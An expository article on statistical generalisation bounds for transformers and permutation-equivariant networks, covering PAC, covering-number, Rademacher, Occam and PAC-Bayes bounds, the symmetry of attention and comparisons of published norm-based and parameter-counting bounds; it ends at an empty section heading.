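# Generalisation bounds for transformers and permutation-equivariant networks

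## What a generalisation bound says, and the networks it is applied to

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The limit holds with high probability over the draw of the training data. Its size depends on the number of training examples and on some measure of how many different functions training could have produced. Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed much of the theory around 1970, as Alquier (2021) recounts in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. Valiant later named such guarantees "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

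Much of the newer work concerns two kinds of network. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Permutation-equivariant networks process a collection of elements, such as the points of a three-dimensional scan, and reordering the elements reorders the output in the same way. The two kinds overlap because the core operation of a transformer is itself permutation-equivariant.

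### Training loss, expected loss and the gap between them

A learner starts with a hypothesis class H, for example all the functions that one network can compute as its weights vary. It receives n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and picks a function h from H. A loss ℓ between 0 and 1 scores each prediction; for classification it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Two averages then matter:

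training loss: R̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

expected loss: R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], the average over new examples from the same distribution.

The generalisation gap is R(h) − R̂(h). The excess risk is R(h) − inf R(g), where g ranges over a reference class, often H itself. It compares the model with the best in that class and does not involve the training loss.

Either the generalisation gap or the excess risk can be large while the other is close to zero. Suppose a random fifth of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, in both the training data and new data. A model that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, but predicts the correct class on new inputs has a training loss of 0 and an expected loss of 0.2. Its gap is 0.2 and its excess risk is zero. A model that always answers "class one" has hardly any gap but probably a large excess risk.

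A bound on the gap that holds for every function in H also bounds the excess risk, but the reverse is not true. If h minimises the training loss over H and g is the best function in H, then R̂(h) ≤ R̂(g), so the excess risk of h is at most twice the largest absolute gap in H. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess risk of transformers directly, by a different method, so its rates are not comparable line by line with bounds on the gap.

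For a function fixed before seeing the data, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. Training selects a function using the data, which biases the estimate and creates a gap between the two losses. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares the learner to a coach who lets many archers shoot once each and sends the one with the best shot to the competition. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky. The usual solution is a uniform bound, which holds for every function in H at once. It therefore covers whichever function training selects, along with many that training would never select.

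These theorems assume that the examples are independent and that new data come from the same source. None of them applies to Seldin's example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and used on Twitter.

### The bound for a finite class

Start with a single function h, fixed in advance. Its n losses are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can fall below that mean:

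Pr[R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Now let H contain |H| functions. The probability that at least one of them has a gap of ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (this step is the union bound), that is, |H| exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

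Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, it grows slowly as the class gets larger. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.012 for a single function and about 0.029 for the best of a million. But if the size of the class grows exponentially with n, the bound does not shrink as data is added. In Seldin's example, a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, H contains all 2²ⁿ possible rules, and the learner sees n students. Some rule fits those n students perfectly, but the learner can only guess about the rest, so its expected loss is at least 1/4. The formula gives √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83 here, which is a valid bound but too loose to be of much use.

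Neural networks sit on the wrong side of this line. Take a network with 10⁹ parameters of 16 bits each. The weights have 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹⁰ possible settings, so ln|H| ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰. With n = 10⁹ independent examples the bound on the gap is

√(1.1 × 10¹⁰ / (2 × 10⁹)) ≈ 2.35,

and the ln(1/δ) term is too small to show. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Bringing it down to 1 takes about 5.5 billion examples, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes some 550 billion. None of this is evidence that the network generalises badly; the calculation merely fails to rule it out.

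The example's assumption of finite-precision weights also appears in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), which works with fixed-precision transformers throughout. The paper's bounds depend on both the number and the length of the training strings. For a fixed total number of tokens, using longer strings can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than using more strings. The formula above cannot capture this effect because n counts only the number of examples.

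### Infinite classes: covering, random signs and Dudley's integral

Theory usually treats weights as real numbers, which makes ln|H| infinite. But two functions with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal losses, and there is no need to count them separately. The covering number expresses this. In the version that Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, use, N(H, ε) is the smallest number of representatives in H such that every h has a representative ĥ with

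maxᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − ĥ(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ε

on the sample points, for the worst choice of n points.

Getting from outputs to losses also requires the Lipschitz constant. For a function f, this is the smallest K with ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y, or the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. For a linear map x ↦ Wx with Euclidean distances, it is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest singular value. The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants, so 24 layers with a constant of 1.5 each could stretch a distance by a factor of about 17,000. Depth is therefore a recurring problem for bounds built this way.

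Suppose now that the loss has Lipschitz constant K in the prediction, and that the representatives are good to within ε on all possible inputs, not only on the sample. The finite-class bound applies to the representatives. Moving from h to ĥ costs at most Kε in expected loss, and moving back costs at most Kε in training loss, so

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √((ln N(H, ε) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n) + 2Kε.

A finer cover shrinks the last term and enlarges the first. How fast ln N grows depends on the assumptions about the weights. Rounding each weight to a grid makes ln N proportional to the number of weights. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, call the result a parameter-counting bound, in which matrix dimensions appear outside the logarithm and matrix norms inside it. In a norm-based bound, the norms appear outside the logarithm and the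 dimensions inside. Such a bound can stay moderate for a network with more parameters than examples, provided training keeps the norms small.

A cover of the sample points alone is much smaller than a cover of all inputs, but it depends on the data, and the union bound above does not allow that. Rademacher complexity gets round the difficulty. Toss a fair coin for each example to get signs σᵢ = ±1, and ask how well the best function in H can line up with them:

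Rad(H, S) = (1/n) E_σ[ sup over h in H of Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

For a class with a single function this is zero. For a class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce every pattern of signs on the sample S, it is 1. In between, it measures how readily the class fits pure noise. Trauger and Tewari state the resulting bound as follows, for losses of size at most c: with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

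|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ 2 Rad(ℓ∘H, S) + 4c √(2 ln(4/δ) / n),

where ℓ∘H is the class of loss functions that the members of H produce.

Nobody computes Rademacher complexity for a transformer directly. Dudley's integral bounds it through covering numbers:

Rad(H, S) ≤ c′ · inf over α ≥ 0 of ( α + ∫ from α to ∞ of √(ln N(H, ε) / n) dε ),

with c′ a constant. The idea is to approximate each function in stages, first by a coarse representative and then by ever smaller corrections. Fine scales have many representatives, but the corrections there are small, so each scale contributes only in proportion to its size. At scale α the counting stops and the remaining error goes into the bound as it is.

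One case is worth doing by hand, because the covering bounds for transformers mostly have this form. Suppose that ln N(H, ε) ≤ C/ε² and that no function in H exceeds A in size. The integral then stops at A, and its value is √(C/n) · ln(A/α). Choosing α = √(C/n) gives

√(C/n) · (1 + ln(A √(n/C))),

which, up to constants, is the main term in the lemma that Edelman and colleagues use. Apart from the logarithm, C has taken over the role of ln|H|. Most of the labour in a covering proof goes into finding C.

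### Charging for the function learnt instead of the class

Covering numbers and Rademacher complexity are properties of the whole class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects that such properties are the wrong thing to measure for deep networks. A large network can fit random labels, so its Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum, whichever function training finds. An old alternative needs only a small change to the union bound.

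In the finite-class proof every function gets the same share, δ/|H|, of the tolerated failure probability. Nothing requires equal shares. Choose weights P(h) ≥ 0 that sum to at most 1, before seeing the data, and give h the share P(h)δ. The same two steps yield the Occam bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

H may now be countably infinite. When H is finite, setting every weight to 1/|H| gives the earlier formula. P does not have to represent a belief. The bound still holds if P is badly chosen, but it is loose. Adjusting P after looking at the data makes the bound invalid.

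A natural choice is to fix a coding scheme in advance and let P(h) halve with every additional bit in the description of h. For a function that takes k bits to describe, ln(1/P(h)) is then k ln 2. A bound of 0.1 from 10⁹ examples would require compressing the billion-parameter network above from the 2 gigabytes of its raw weights to a description of about 29 million bits, or 3.6 megabytes.

The PAC-Bayes bound goes a step further and replaces the single function by a probability distribution Q over H, from which the predictor draws a fresh function each time. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q(h)/P(h))], where P is again a distribution fixed before seeing the data. In the form that Seldin gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

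E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

If Q = P, the learner has learned nothing from the data and the divergence is zero. If Q puts all its mass on one function h of a countable class, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the bound reduces to the Occam bound, up to the small term in √n. Between these extremes, the divergence equals the average of ln(1/P(h)) under Q minus the entropy of Q. Spreading Q over many equally good functions therefore gives a smaller divergence than putting all its mass on one of them.

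Instead of a union bound, the proof uses the inequality E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp f], which holds for any function f on H and involves no probability over the sample. The last term depends on the sample but not on Q, so bounding it with high probability gives a bound that holds for every Q simultaneously, including a Q that the learner chose after seeing the data.

With real-valued weights, Q has to be spread out, because a single point has infinite divergence from any smooth P. If P and Q are Gaussians of the same width s in weight space, centred on the initial weights w₀ and the trained weights w respectively, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/2s². Increasing s reduces the divergence, but the training loss must then stay low across a wider region around w.

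### Symmetry, and two layers that have it

A group is a set of reversible transformations that is closed under composition. The most important one here is the group of all permutations of T elements, which has T! members. The orbit of an input is the set of inputs the group can turn it into. For example, under permutation, the orbit of (1, 3, 5) contains six triples and the orbit of (1, 1, 5) contains three. *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks* (Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano, 2019) defines a function f as invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in the group and every x, and as equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x). An invariant network gives the same output for every input in an orbit, so it can distinguish fewer inputs, and bounds based on counting orbits use this fact.

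Sannai and colleagues take as their first example Deep Sets, a network for set-valued inputs from 2017. Its equivariant layers multiply a vector x of T numbers by the matrix

W = λI + γ11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is the column of T ones, and then apply the ReLU function max(0, ·) to each entry. Entry i of Wx is λxᵢ + γ Σⱼ xⱼ: its own value times λ, plus the total times γ. To check equivariance, let Π be a permutation matrix. Reordering does not change a total, so 1ᵀΠx = 1ᵀx, and a column of ones looks the same in any order, so Π1 = 1. Hence

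WΠx = λΠx + γ1(1ᵀx) = Π(λx + γ1(1ᵀx)) = ΠWx.

With λ = 2 and γ = 1, the input (1, 3, 5) becomes (11, 15, 19), and (3, 1, 5) becomes (15, 11, 19). The ReLU acts on every entry in the same way, so it preserves equivariance, as does adding the same bias to every entry. This matrix has only two free weights, compared with T² for an unrestricted T × T matrix. Summing the entries after the last such layer makes the network permutation-invariant, and it stays invariant if an ordinary fully connected layer follows.

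Self-attention looks quite different but has the same symmetry. Let X be a T × d matrix with one row per token. In the definition of Edelman and colleagues, a self-attention layer computes

f(X) = σ( softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ) XW_V ) W_C.

The matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_C hold trained weights, and their sizes do not depend on T. The product A = XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ is a T × T table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. The softmax exponentiates each row and divides it by its sum, which turns the scores into non-negative weights adding up to 1. Each token then receives a weighted average of the rows of XW_V, and σ is a fixed function applied entry by entry. (Practical transformers also divide the scores by a constant, which one can absorb into W_Q.)

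Replacing X by ΠX changes the scores from A to ΠAΠᵀ, which is A with its rows and columns reordered. The softmax acts on each row separately, and reordering the entries of a row reorders its output in the same way, so the result is Π softmax(A) Πᵀ. Multiplying this by ΠXW_V gives Π softmax(A)XW_V, because ΠᵀΠ = I. Neither σ nor W_C changes the order of the rows, so f(ΠX) = Πf(X).

*Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding statement for a complete transformer encoder, in which every token may attend to every other. The parts other than attention (normalisation, feed-forward layers and skip connections) apply the same operation to each token separately, so they preserve the symmetry.

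### Why a language model does not have this symmetry

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a language network needs information about word order to tell them apart. The simplest way to give a transformer this information is to add a matrix E of positional encodings, one row per position, to the input X, so that the network computes f(X + E). Reordering the tokens gives f(ΠX + E). Equivariance would require this to equal Πf(X + E), which is f(ΠX + ΠE), but the two generally differ because the encodings do not move with the tokens. Rotary encodings also break the symmetry, because they make the attention scores depend on the distance between two positions.

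This is consistent with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, who permute the rows after adding the positional encodings, so each token keeps its original encoding when it moves. The layers above the input are equivariant to this permutation, but the map from an ordered text to its output is not. For architectures that include decoders, they prove a different equivariance, under reordering of the d features within each token, which requires reordering the weights to match. This second result shows that different weights can represent the same computation, and does not concern word order.

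Language models that generate text also use a causal mask M, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask sets the score of token i for token j to minus infinity whenever j comes after i. The argument above requires the scores to go from A + M to Π(A + M)Πᵀ, but they go to ΠAΠᵀ + M. The two agree for all A only if ΠMΠᵀ = M, which holds only when Π is the identity, because every other permutation changes which tokens come earlier. With two tokens, for example, the token that starts first attends only to itself, but after a swap it attends to both.

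So the mask breaks the symmetry even in a model without positional encodings. In a single masked layer, the last token's output still doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens, because it averages over all of them. In a second layer it generally does, because the vectors being averaged already depend on the tokens that came before them.

A language model is thus not permutation-equivariant in its token order, and this determines which bounds apply to it. The finite-class, Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds make no assumptions about the architecture, so they apply unchanged if the examples are independent and the loss is bounded. Successive tokens of one text are not independent, so n must count independently drawn texts rather than tokens. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, has no upper limit. Wilson points to versions of the bounds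 that allow for dependent tokens and unbounded losses.

Covering arguments also still apply, because they do not use symmetry. Edelman and colleagues show that a fixed matrix of encodings acts like a shift of the input, so if token vectors have length at most B and encodings have length at most B_E, then B + B_E replaces B in the bound. If training also adjusts the encodings, the cover has to include them, and the logarithm of its size may grow linearly with T rather than like ln T. The covering proof also works with a causal mask, because it relies on the softmax weights changing, in total, by at most twice the largest change in any score, and this remains true when some entries in a row are masked.

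Orbit counting does not carry over to language models, because it requires every function in the class to treat all orderings of an input alike. When this condition holds, as it does for Deep Sets and for an encoder without positional information whose outputs are summed at the end, orbit counting divides the number of distinguishable inputs by up to T!. Even if a particular language model had learnt to ignore word order on some task, a uniform bound would still have to hold for all the other functions in its class, which can depend on word order.

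## Covering a transformer layer by layer

Covering arguments, which also work for language models, require a constant C such that the log size of the cover is at most C/ε². The bound on the generalisation gap is then roughly √(C/n). To find C for a transformer, we first cover a single linear map, then an attention head, which combines several linear maps and a softmax, and finally the stacked layers. Edelman and colleagues did this and obtained a C that contains log T, where T is the sequence length. Later work removed the log T but introduced other drawbacks.

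The size of these bounds depends heavily on the choice of matrix norm. The (q,p)-norm of a matrix takes the q-norm of each column and then the p-norm of the results. The (1,1)-norm is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, the (2,1)-norm is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the columns, and the (1,∞)-norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. Some theorems apply these norms to the transposed matrix, which does not affect the comparisons below.

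### Counting linear maps

Take the functions x ↦ w·x, where w has d entries whose absolute values sum to at most B_W. Rounding every entry of w to a grid gives a cover whose log size is proportional to d. Maurey's sparsification lemma often gives a much smaller cover. Suppose f = Σ αᵢVᵢ, where the weights αᵢ are non-negative and sum to at most 1, and each vector Vᵢ has length at most b. Then for every positive whole number k, some average of k of the Vᵢ, with repeats and the zero vector allowed, lies within b/√k of f.

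The proof uses sampling. Suppose we draw k vectors independently, each equal to Vᵢ with probability αᵢ and to the zero vector with the remaining probability. Their average has expected value f, and its mean squared distance from f is at most b²/k. At least one possible draw must therefore have an average within squared distance b²/k of f.

For the vector w, the ingredients are the 2d vectors that have a single non-zero entry, equal to B_W or −B_W. There are at most (2d+1)ᵏ ways to choose k of them, and accuracy ε needs k = B_W²/ε², so

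ln N ≤ (B_W²/ε²) ln(2d+1).

With B_W = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000,000, this is about 1,450. The standard cover of the whole unit ball has a log size of d ln(1 + 2/ε), which is about three million.

According to Trauger and Tewari, *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes* (Zhang, 2002) was the first paper to use Maurey's lemma in this way. In the version relevant to attention, w and x have Euclidean lengths of at most B_W and B_X, and the cover has to be accurate only at N given points. The log of the cover's size is then about B_X²B_W²/ε² times a logarithm of N.

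A greedy procedure shows where this comes from. It starts with ŵ = 0. Whenever some point xᵢ has |(w − ŵ)·xᵢ| > ε, it adds or subtracts (ε/B_X²)xᵢ, with the sign that reduces the error. Expanding the square shows that each step lowers ‖w − ŵ‖² by at least ε²/B_X². Since ‖w − ŵ‖² starts at B_W² or less, the procedure stops after at most B_X²B_W²/ε² steps. Each step picks one of N points and one of two signs, so there are at most (2N + 1)^(B_X²B_W²/ε²) possible final values of ŵ. This bound depends on N, the number of points at which ŵ has to be accurate, but not on the dimension d.

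A matrix has one weight vector for each output coordinate, of length b_j for coordinate j. The squared errors of the coordinates have to add up to at most ε², and the cheapest way to share this out is in proportion to b_j. The total number of steps is then B_X²(Σ b_j)²/ε², and Σ b_j is a (2,1)-norm. Every step must also specify a coordinate, which puts d inside the logarithm. This matches the lemma that Edelman and colleagues use:

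ln N ≲ (B_X²B_W²/ε²) ln(dN),

where B_W now limits the (2,1)-norm and ≲ hides constants and minor logarithms.

### One attention head

When the model uses a head's output at only one token, with vector x_c, the head gives each token t the score s_t = x_tᵀWx_c, where W is the product of the query and key matrices. The softmax turns the scores into weights a_t, and the head multiplies the weighted average Σ a_t x_t by W_V. Replacing W with a representative from the cover changes all T scores at once, and the T small errors could add up to a large one.

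They do not, because of a property of the softmax. Its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each weight with respect to each score, has the entries aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) on the diagonal and −aᵢaⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i sum to 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), so those in the whole table sum to at most 2. In other words, the Jacobian's (1,1)-norm is at most 2 for every T. Following the derivatives along the straight line from the old scores s to the new scores s′ gives

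‖softmax(s) − softmax(s′)‖₁ ≤ 2 max_t |s_t − s′_t|.

If each of 1,000 scores is off by up to 0.01, the Euclidean length of the error can reach 0.32, but the attention weights shift by at most 0.02 in total. With a million tokens, the Euclidean error can reach 10, and the limit on the shift is still 0.02. A proof that measured score errors by Euclidean length would need a cover √T times finer for T tokens, which would multiply the covering constant by T.

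The averaged vector therefore moves by at most 2B_X times the largest score error. To control that error, the representative of W must be accurate at every token of every training example, which is nT vectors in total. So N = nT in the linear cover, and T enters only through ln(dnT). W_V needs its own cover, and pairing every representative of W with every representative of W_V multiplies the sizes of the two covers, so their logarithms add. The resulting bound on the gap is a polynomial in the norms times √(ln(dnT)/n), up to further logarithms of n. Edelman and colleagues note in their conference slides that the original draft had a stronger dependence on the width d. In the published version, d appears only inside the logarithm.

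Edelman and colleagues show that a better proof could not remove the logarithm of T if the norms are unlimited, because the pseudo-dimension of the class is then at least log T. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of real-valued functions can split in every possible way, above or below a threshold set for each example. A small construction makes this lower bound plausible. Suppose there are ten examples of 1,024 tokens each, numbered from 0 to 1,023, and token t in example i carries a marker of its position and the i-th binary digit of t. A head that attends only to token t outputs the ten digits of t, one per example. There are as many tokens as patterns of ten binary digits, so the head can produce every pattern. But it needs large weights to single out one token among 1,024.

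### Stacking layers

In the deep networks that Edelman and colleagues analyse, each layer applies attention, the function σ and a further matrix W_C. It also projects every token vector to length at most 1, once before σ and once at the end, in place of the normalisation in real transformers. The networks have no skip connections.

Suppose that representatives have replaced the matrices in all the layers below layer i, and let eᵢ be the largest resulting error in any token vector that enters layer i. Let B_C, B_V and B_QK limit the spectral norms of W_C, W_V and W, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of σ. Then

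eᵢ₊₁ ≤ C eᵢ + ε_C + K B_C ε_V + 2K B_C B_V ε_QK, with C = K B_C B_V (1 + 4B_QK).

The first term is the inherited error multiplied by C, which limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input when token vectors have length at most 1. The last three terms are new errors from replacing the three matrices of layer i. The 1 in C comes from averaging, because if no token vector moves by more than e, no weighted average with fixed weights does either. The 4B_QK comes from the change in the attention weights. Each score depends on two token vectors, both of which have moved, so it can change by up to 2B_QK e, and the softmax inequality doubles this.

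Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that an error made in layer i reaches the output multiplied by C^(L−i). Errors in the first layer grow the most, so the first layer's matrices need the finest covers.

It remains to decide how accurate each cover should be. Suppose matrix j costs c_j/ε_j² in log size, and its error reaches the output multiplied by β_j. Minimising the total cost subject to Σ β_jε_j = ε is an exercise in Lagrange multipliers, with the answer

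ln N = (Σ_j c_j^(1/3) β_j^(2/3))³ / ε².

With C = 1 and 3L similar matrices, the sum has 3L equal terms, so the covering constant grows like L³. Each layer gets only 1/L of the permitted error, which makes its log cover L² times as large, and adding the log covers of L layers gives the third factor of L. The bound on the gap contains the square root of the covering constant, so it grows like L^(3/2).

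If C is larger than 1, the largest terms come from the first layer and are proportional to C^(2(L−1)/3). Cubing this and taking the square root gives C^(L−1). The usual summary of the depth dependence, C^L L^(3/2), combines the two cases and is somewhat pessimistic. If K and the three norm limits are all 1, then C = 5. The powers in the sum then form a geometric series whose total is at most 1.52 times its largest term at any depth, so a constant could replace L^(3/2). The argument does not remove the exponential factor, which is the main reason these bounds are so large for deep networks.

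When a layer has several heads, the error must also be divided among them. Trauger and Tewari note that the multi-layer method gives a factor of H^(3/2) for H heads. For a single layer they get a factor of H, because the Rademacher complexity of a sum of heads is at most the sum of their complexities.

### Removing the sequence length

The logarithm of T arose because the representative had to be accurate at nT token vectors. Trauger and Tewari found d other vectors that do the same job. Suppose the absolute values of the entries of every input x sum to at most B_X. Write x as Σ x_j e_j, where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Then

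‖(W − Ŵ)x‖ ≤ Σ_j |x_j| ‖(W − Ŵ)e_j‖ ≤ max_j ‖(W − Ŵ)B_X e_j‖.

A representative that is accurate to within ε at the d scaled basis vectors B_X e_j is therefore accurate to within ε at every permitted input. This replaces N with d in the linear cover, which then no longer depends on n or T.

From this lemma and Maurey's they derive three covers for k × d matrices:

- For inputs with limited 1-norm and matrices with limited (1,∞)-norm, Maurey's lemma covers each column separately. The log size is d B_W²B_X²/ε² times ln(2k+1).
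- For inputs with limited 1-norm and matrices with limited (2,1)-norm, the lemma of Edelman and colleagues, applied at the basis vectors, gives B_W²B_X²/ε² times ln(dk), up to minor logarithms.
- For inputs with limited Euclidean length and matrices with limited (1,1)-norm, Maurey's lemma applies to the whole matrix written out as one long vector. The log size is B_W²B_X²/ε² times ln(2dk+1). This cover does not need the basis vectors, since it approximates the matrix itself and hence its action on every input.

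A (1,1)-norm can be d times as large as the (1,∞)-norm of the same matrix, so the extra factor of d in the (1,∞) cover does not make it the worst of the three. Trauger and Tewari point out that the other two covers would carry a factor of d² if all three were compared under the same norm.

For one layer, only the matrix W inside the softmax needs a cover. For any vectors w and u, w·u is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest entry of u in absolute value. The proof uses this inequality to pull out first the output vector w, then W_C and then W_V, each at the cost of a factor equal to its norm. With Euclidean inputs and the (1,1)-norm of W limited to B₁₁, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times

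B · [ (B_X³α/√n)(1 + ln(√n/(B_X²α))) + B_X √(ln(2d)/n) ], where α = B₁₁√(2 ln(2d²+1)).

B is the product of K and the norm limits on w, W_C and W_V. T does not appear, and d appears only inside logarithms.

In this proof, N could be n instead of nT even with the older cover, because the model's output is read at one token and W therefore acts on only one vector per example. The basis vectors matter more in a deep network, where every layer below the last must produce accurate vectors for all T tokens. For deep networks, Trauger and Tewari insert their covers into the recursion of Edelman and colleagues, and the factor C^L L^(3/2) remains. The (1,1) cover fits this setting best because projecting a vector to Euclidean length 1 still allows a 1-norm of √d, so the two covers that need a limited 1-norm lose a factor of d between layers.

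Trauger and Tewari also extend the result to BERT-style training, in which the model predicts a hidden word from the rest of the text. The model outputs a score for each word in the vocabulary instead of a single number. The cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any score, because its gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct word, whose absolute values sum to at most 2. A general inequality for vector-valued outputs then multiplies the complexity by about the square root of the vocabulary size, or about 220 for 50,000 words. The final bound on the generalisation gap also requires a loss with an upper limit, such as clipped cross-entropy.

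"Independent of sequence length" here means with the norms held fixed, and whether they can stay fixed depends on what the head has to do. For a softmax to give half its weight to one token out of T, that token's score must exceed the lowest score by at least ln(T − 1). All scores lie between −B_X²‖W‖ and B_X²‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, so the head needs

‖W‖ ≥ ln(T − 1) / (2B_X²).

The (1,1)-norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. If the norms of the token vectors stay fixed, a head that picks out single tokens therefore needs a larger B₁₁ as texts get longer, and the bound again depends on log T, through B₁₁. This is consistent with the lower bound of Edelman and colleagues, which assumes unbounded norms. A head that averages over many tokens doesn't need B₁₁ to grow.

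### Counting weights instead of measuring norms

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already proved a parameter-counting bound without T in *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability and Latent Variable Models*.

Such a bound need not depend on T. The number of weights in a head does not depend on T, and by the softmax inequality, changing W by δ in spectral norm moves the averaged token vector by at most 2B_X³δ for any T. The weights can therefore be rounded to a grid whose spacing does not depend on T, and the log size of the cover is about the number of weights times ln(norms/ε).

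Trauger and Tewari object that such a bound can become vacuous when a network has more weights than examples, and that small weights barely improve it. Both objections are fair, but a norm-based bound is better only if the norms are small. The table compares the covering constants for two 64 × 64 matrices W that preserve the length of every vector, the identity matrix and a dense rotation whose entries are all ±1/8. The inputs have Euclidean length 1, so their 1-norm can be as large as 8. The constants omit logarithms, and each norm limit is just high enough to admit the matrix.

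| Cover | Identity matrix | Dense rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, (2,1)-norm | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Trauger and Tewari, (1,∞)-norm | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Trauger and Tewari, (2,1)-norm | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Trauger and Tewari, (1,1)-norm | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Number of weights | 4,096 | 4,096 |

None of the norm-based covers has a smaller constant than the count of weights, although the spectral norm is only 1. For the (1,1) cover to do better, the absolute values of the 4,096 entries would have to sum to less than 64, an average of less than 1/64 per entry. Sparse inputs also help, since the constant of the (1,∞) cover for the identity matrix drops to 64 if the 1-norm of the inputs is at most 1. Removing T thus imposes a limit that is easy for sparse matrices to meet but not for dense ones. Bounds based on rank or on the whole set of singular values are meant to avoid this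 limit.

Parameter counting has another advantage in deep networks, because the amplification factor C^L appears inside the logarithm and contributes only L ln C. Since the number of weights also grows in proportion to L, the bound on the gap grows roughly like L times d rather than exponentially.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders*, provide an explicit bound of this type for a practical task. A channel decoder recovers a message from a noisy transmission, using the parity checks that an error-correcting code adds to it. The transformer in question, the Error Correction Code Transformer, receives one token per transmitted bit and one per parity check. T is the sum of the two. The loss is the share of bits that the decoder gets wrong. For a single attention layer, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

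4/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) + 12 √( (T + (2u+2)d²) ln(18√(nd) B T²) / n ),

where u is the factor by which the feed-forward part widens the vectors and B is a product of powers of the norm limits. The count (2u+2)d² covers the attention and feed-forward matrices. The separate T fits the output layer, which has T trained weights for every bit that it predicts. Sequence length therefore comes back here in a stronger form than a logarithm, because this network, unlike the ones above, has weights tied to positions.

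For a small code with T = 10, and with d = 32, u = 4 and B = 1, the last term drops below 1 only at about 26 million examples. This is less of an obstacle than it would be for text, because the decoder can learn from noisy copies of the all-zero codeword alone, and a computer can generate as many as needed.

These decoders also use a mask determined by the code's parity checks. A bit may attend to any check that involves it and to any bit that shares a check with it. The (7,4) Hamming code, for example, has seven bits and three checks, so there are 100 attention scores, and the mask keeps 64 of them. Zhang and colleagues show that masking lowers their limit on how much the output can change when the weights change, with a square-root dependence on how sparse the attention is. A coarser grid of weights then gives the same accuracy, so the cover is smaller and the generalisation bound is tighter.

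How much masking tightens the bound depends on where that limit appears in it. In a parameter-counting bound, the limit is inside the logarithm. If the limit falls with the square root of the share of entries kept, the Hamming mask multiplies it by 0.8. In the example above, this takes 0.22 off a logarithm of nearly 18 and lowers the bound by less than 1 per cent. Keeping only one entry in a hundred would lower the bound by about 7 per cent. Masking does not change the bound's order of growth.

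### The bounds side by side

All the entries leave out constants. C is the amplification factor of one layer.

| Bound | Limits on the weights | T | d | L | n | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | (2,1)-norm and spectral norm | √ln T | inside a logarithm | C^L L^(3/2) | 1/√n, times logarithms | one or more |
| Trauger and Tewari, single layer | (1,1)-norm for W, 1-norm limits for the rest | none at fixed norms | √ln d | does not apply | (ln n)/√n | one |
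| Trauger and Tewari, deep | (1,1)-norm and spectral norm | none at fixed norms | √ln d | C^L L^(3/2) | (ln n)/√n | one or more |
| Parameter counting, the type used by Zhang, Liu and colleagues | norms inside a logarithm | none | about d | about L | 1/√n, times logarithms | one or more |
| Zhang and colleagues, decoder | spectral norms and largest entry, inside a logarithm | √T, times √ln T | about d | does not apply | √(ln n / n) | one, with an extension to several |

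The norm columns matter most when comparing bounds in the table. A bound with a better dependence on T is not a better bound if it uses a norm that is eight times as large for the same matrix.

### Experiments with sparse functions

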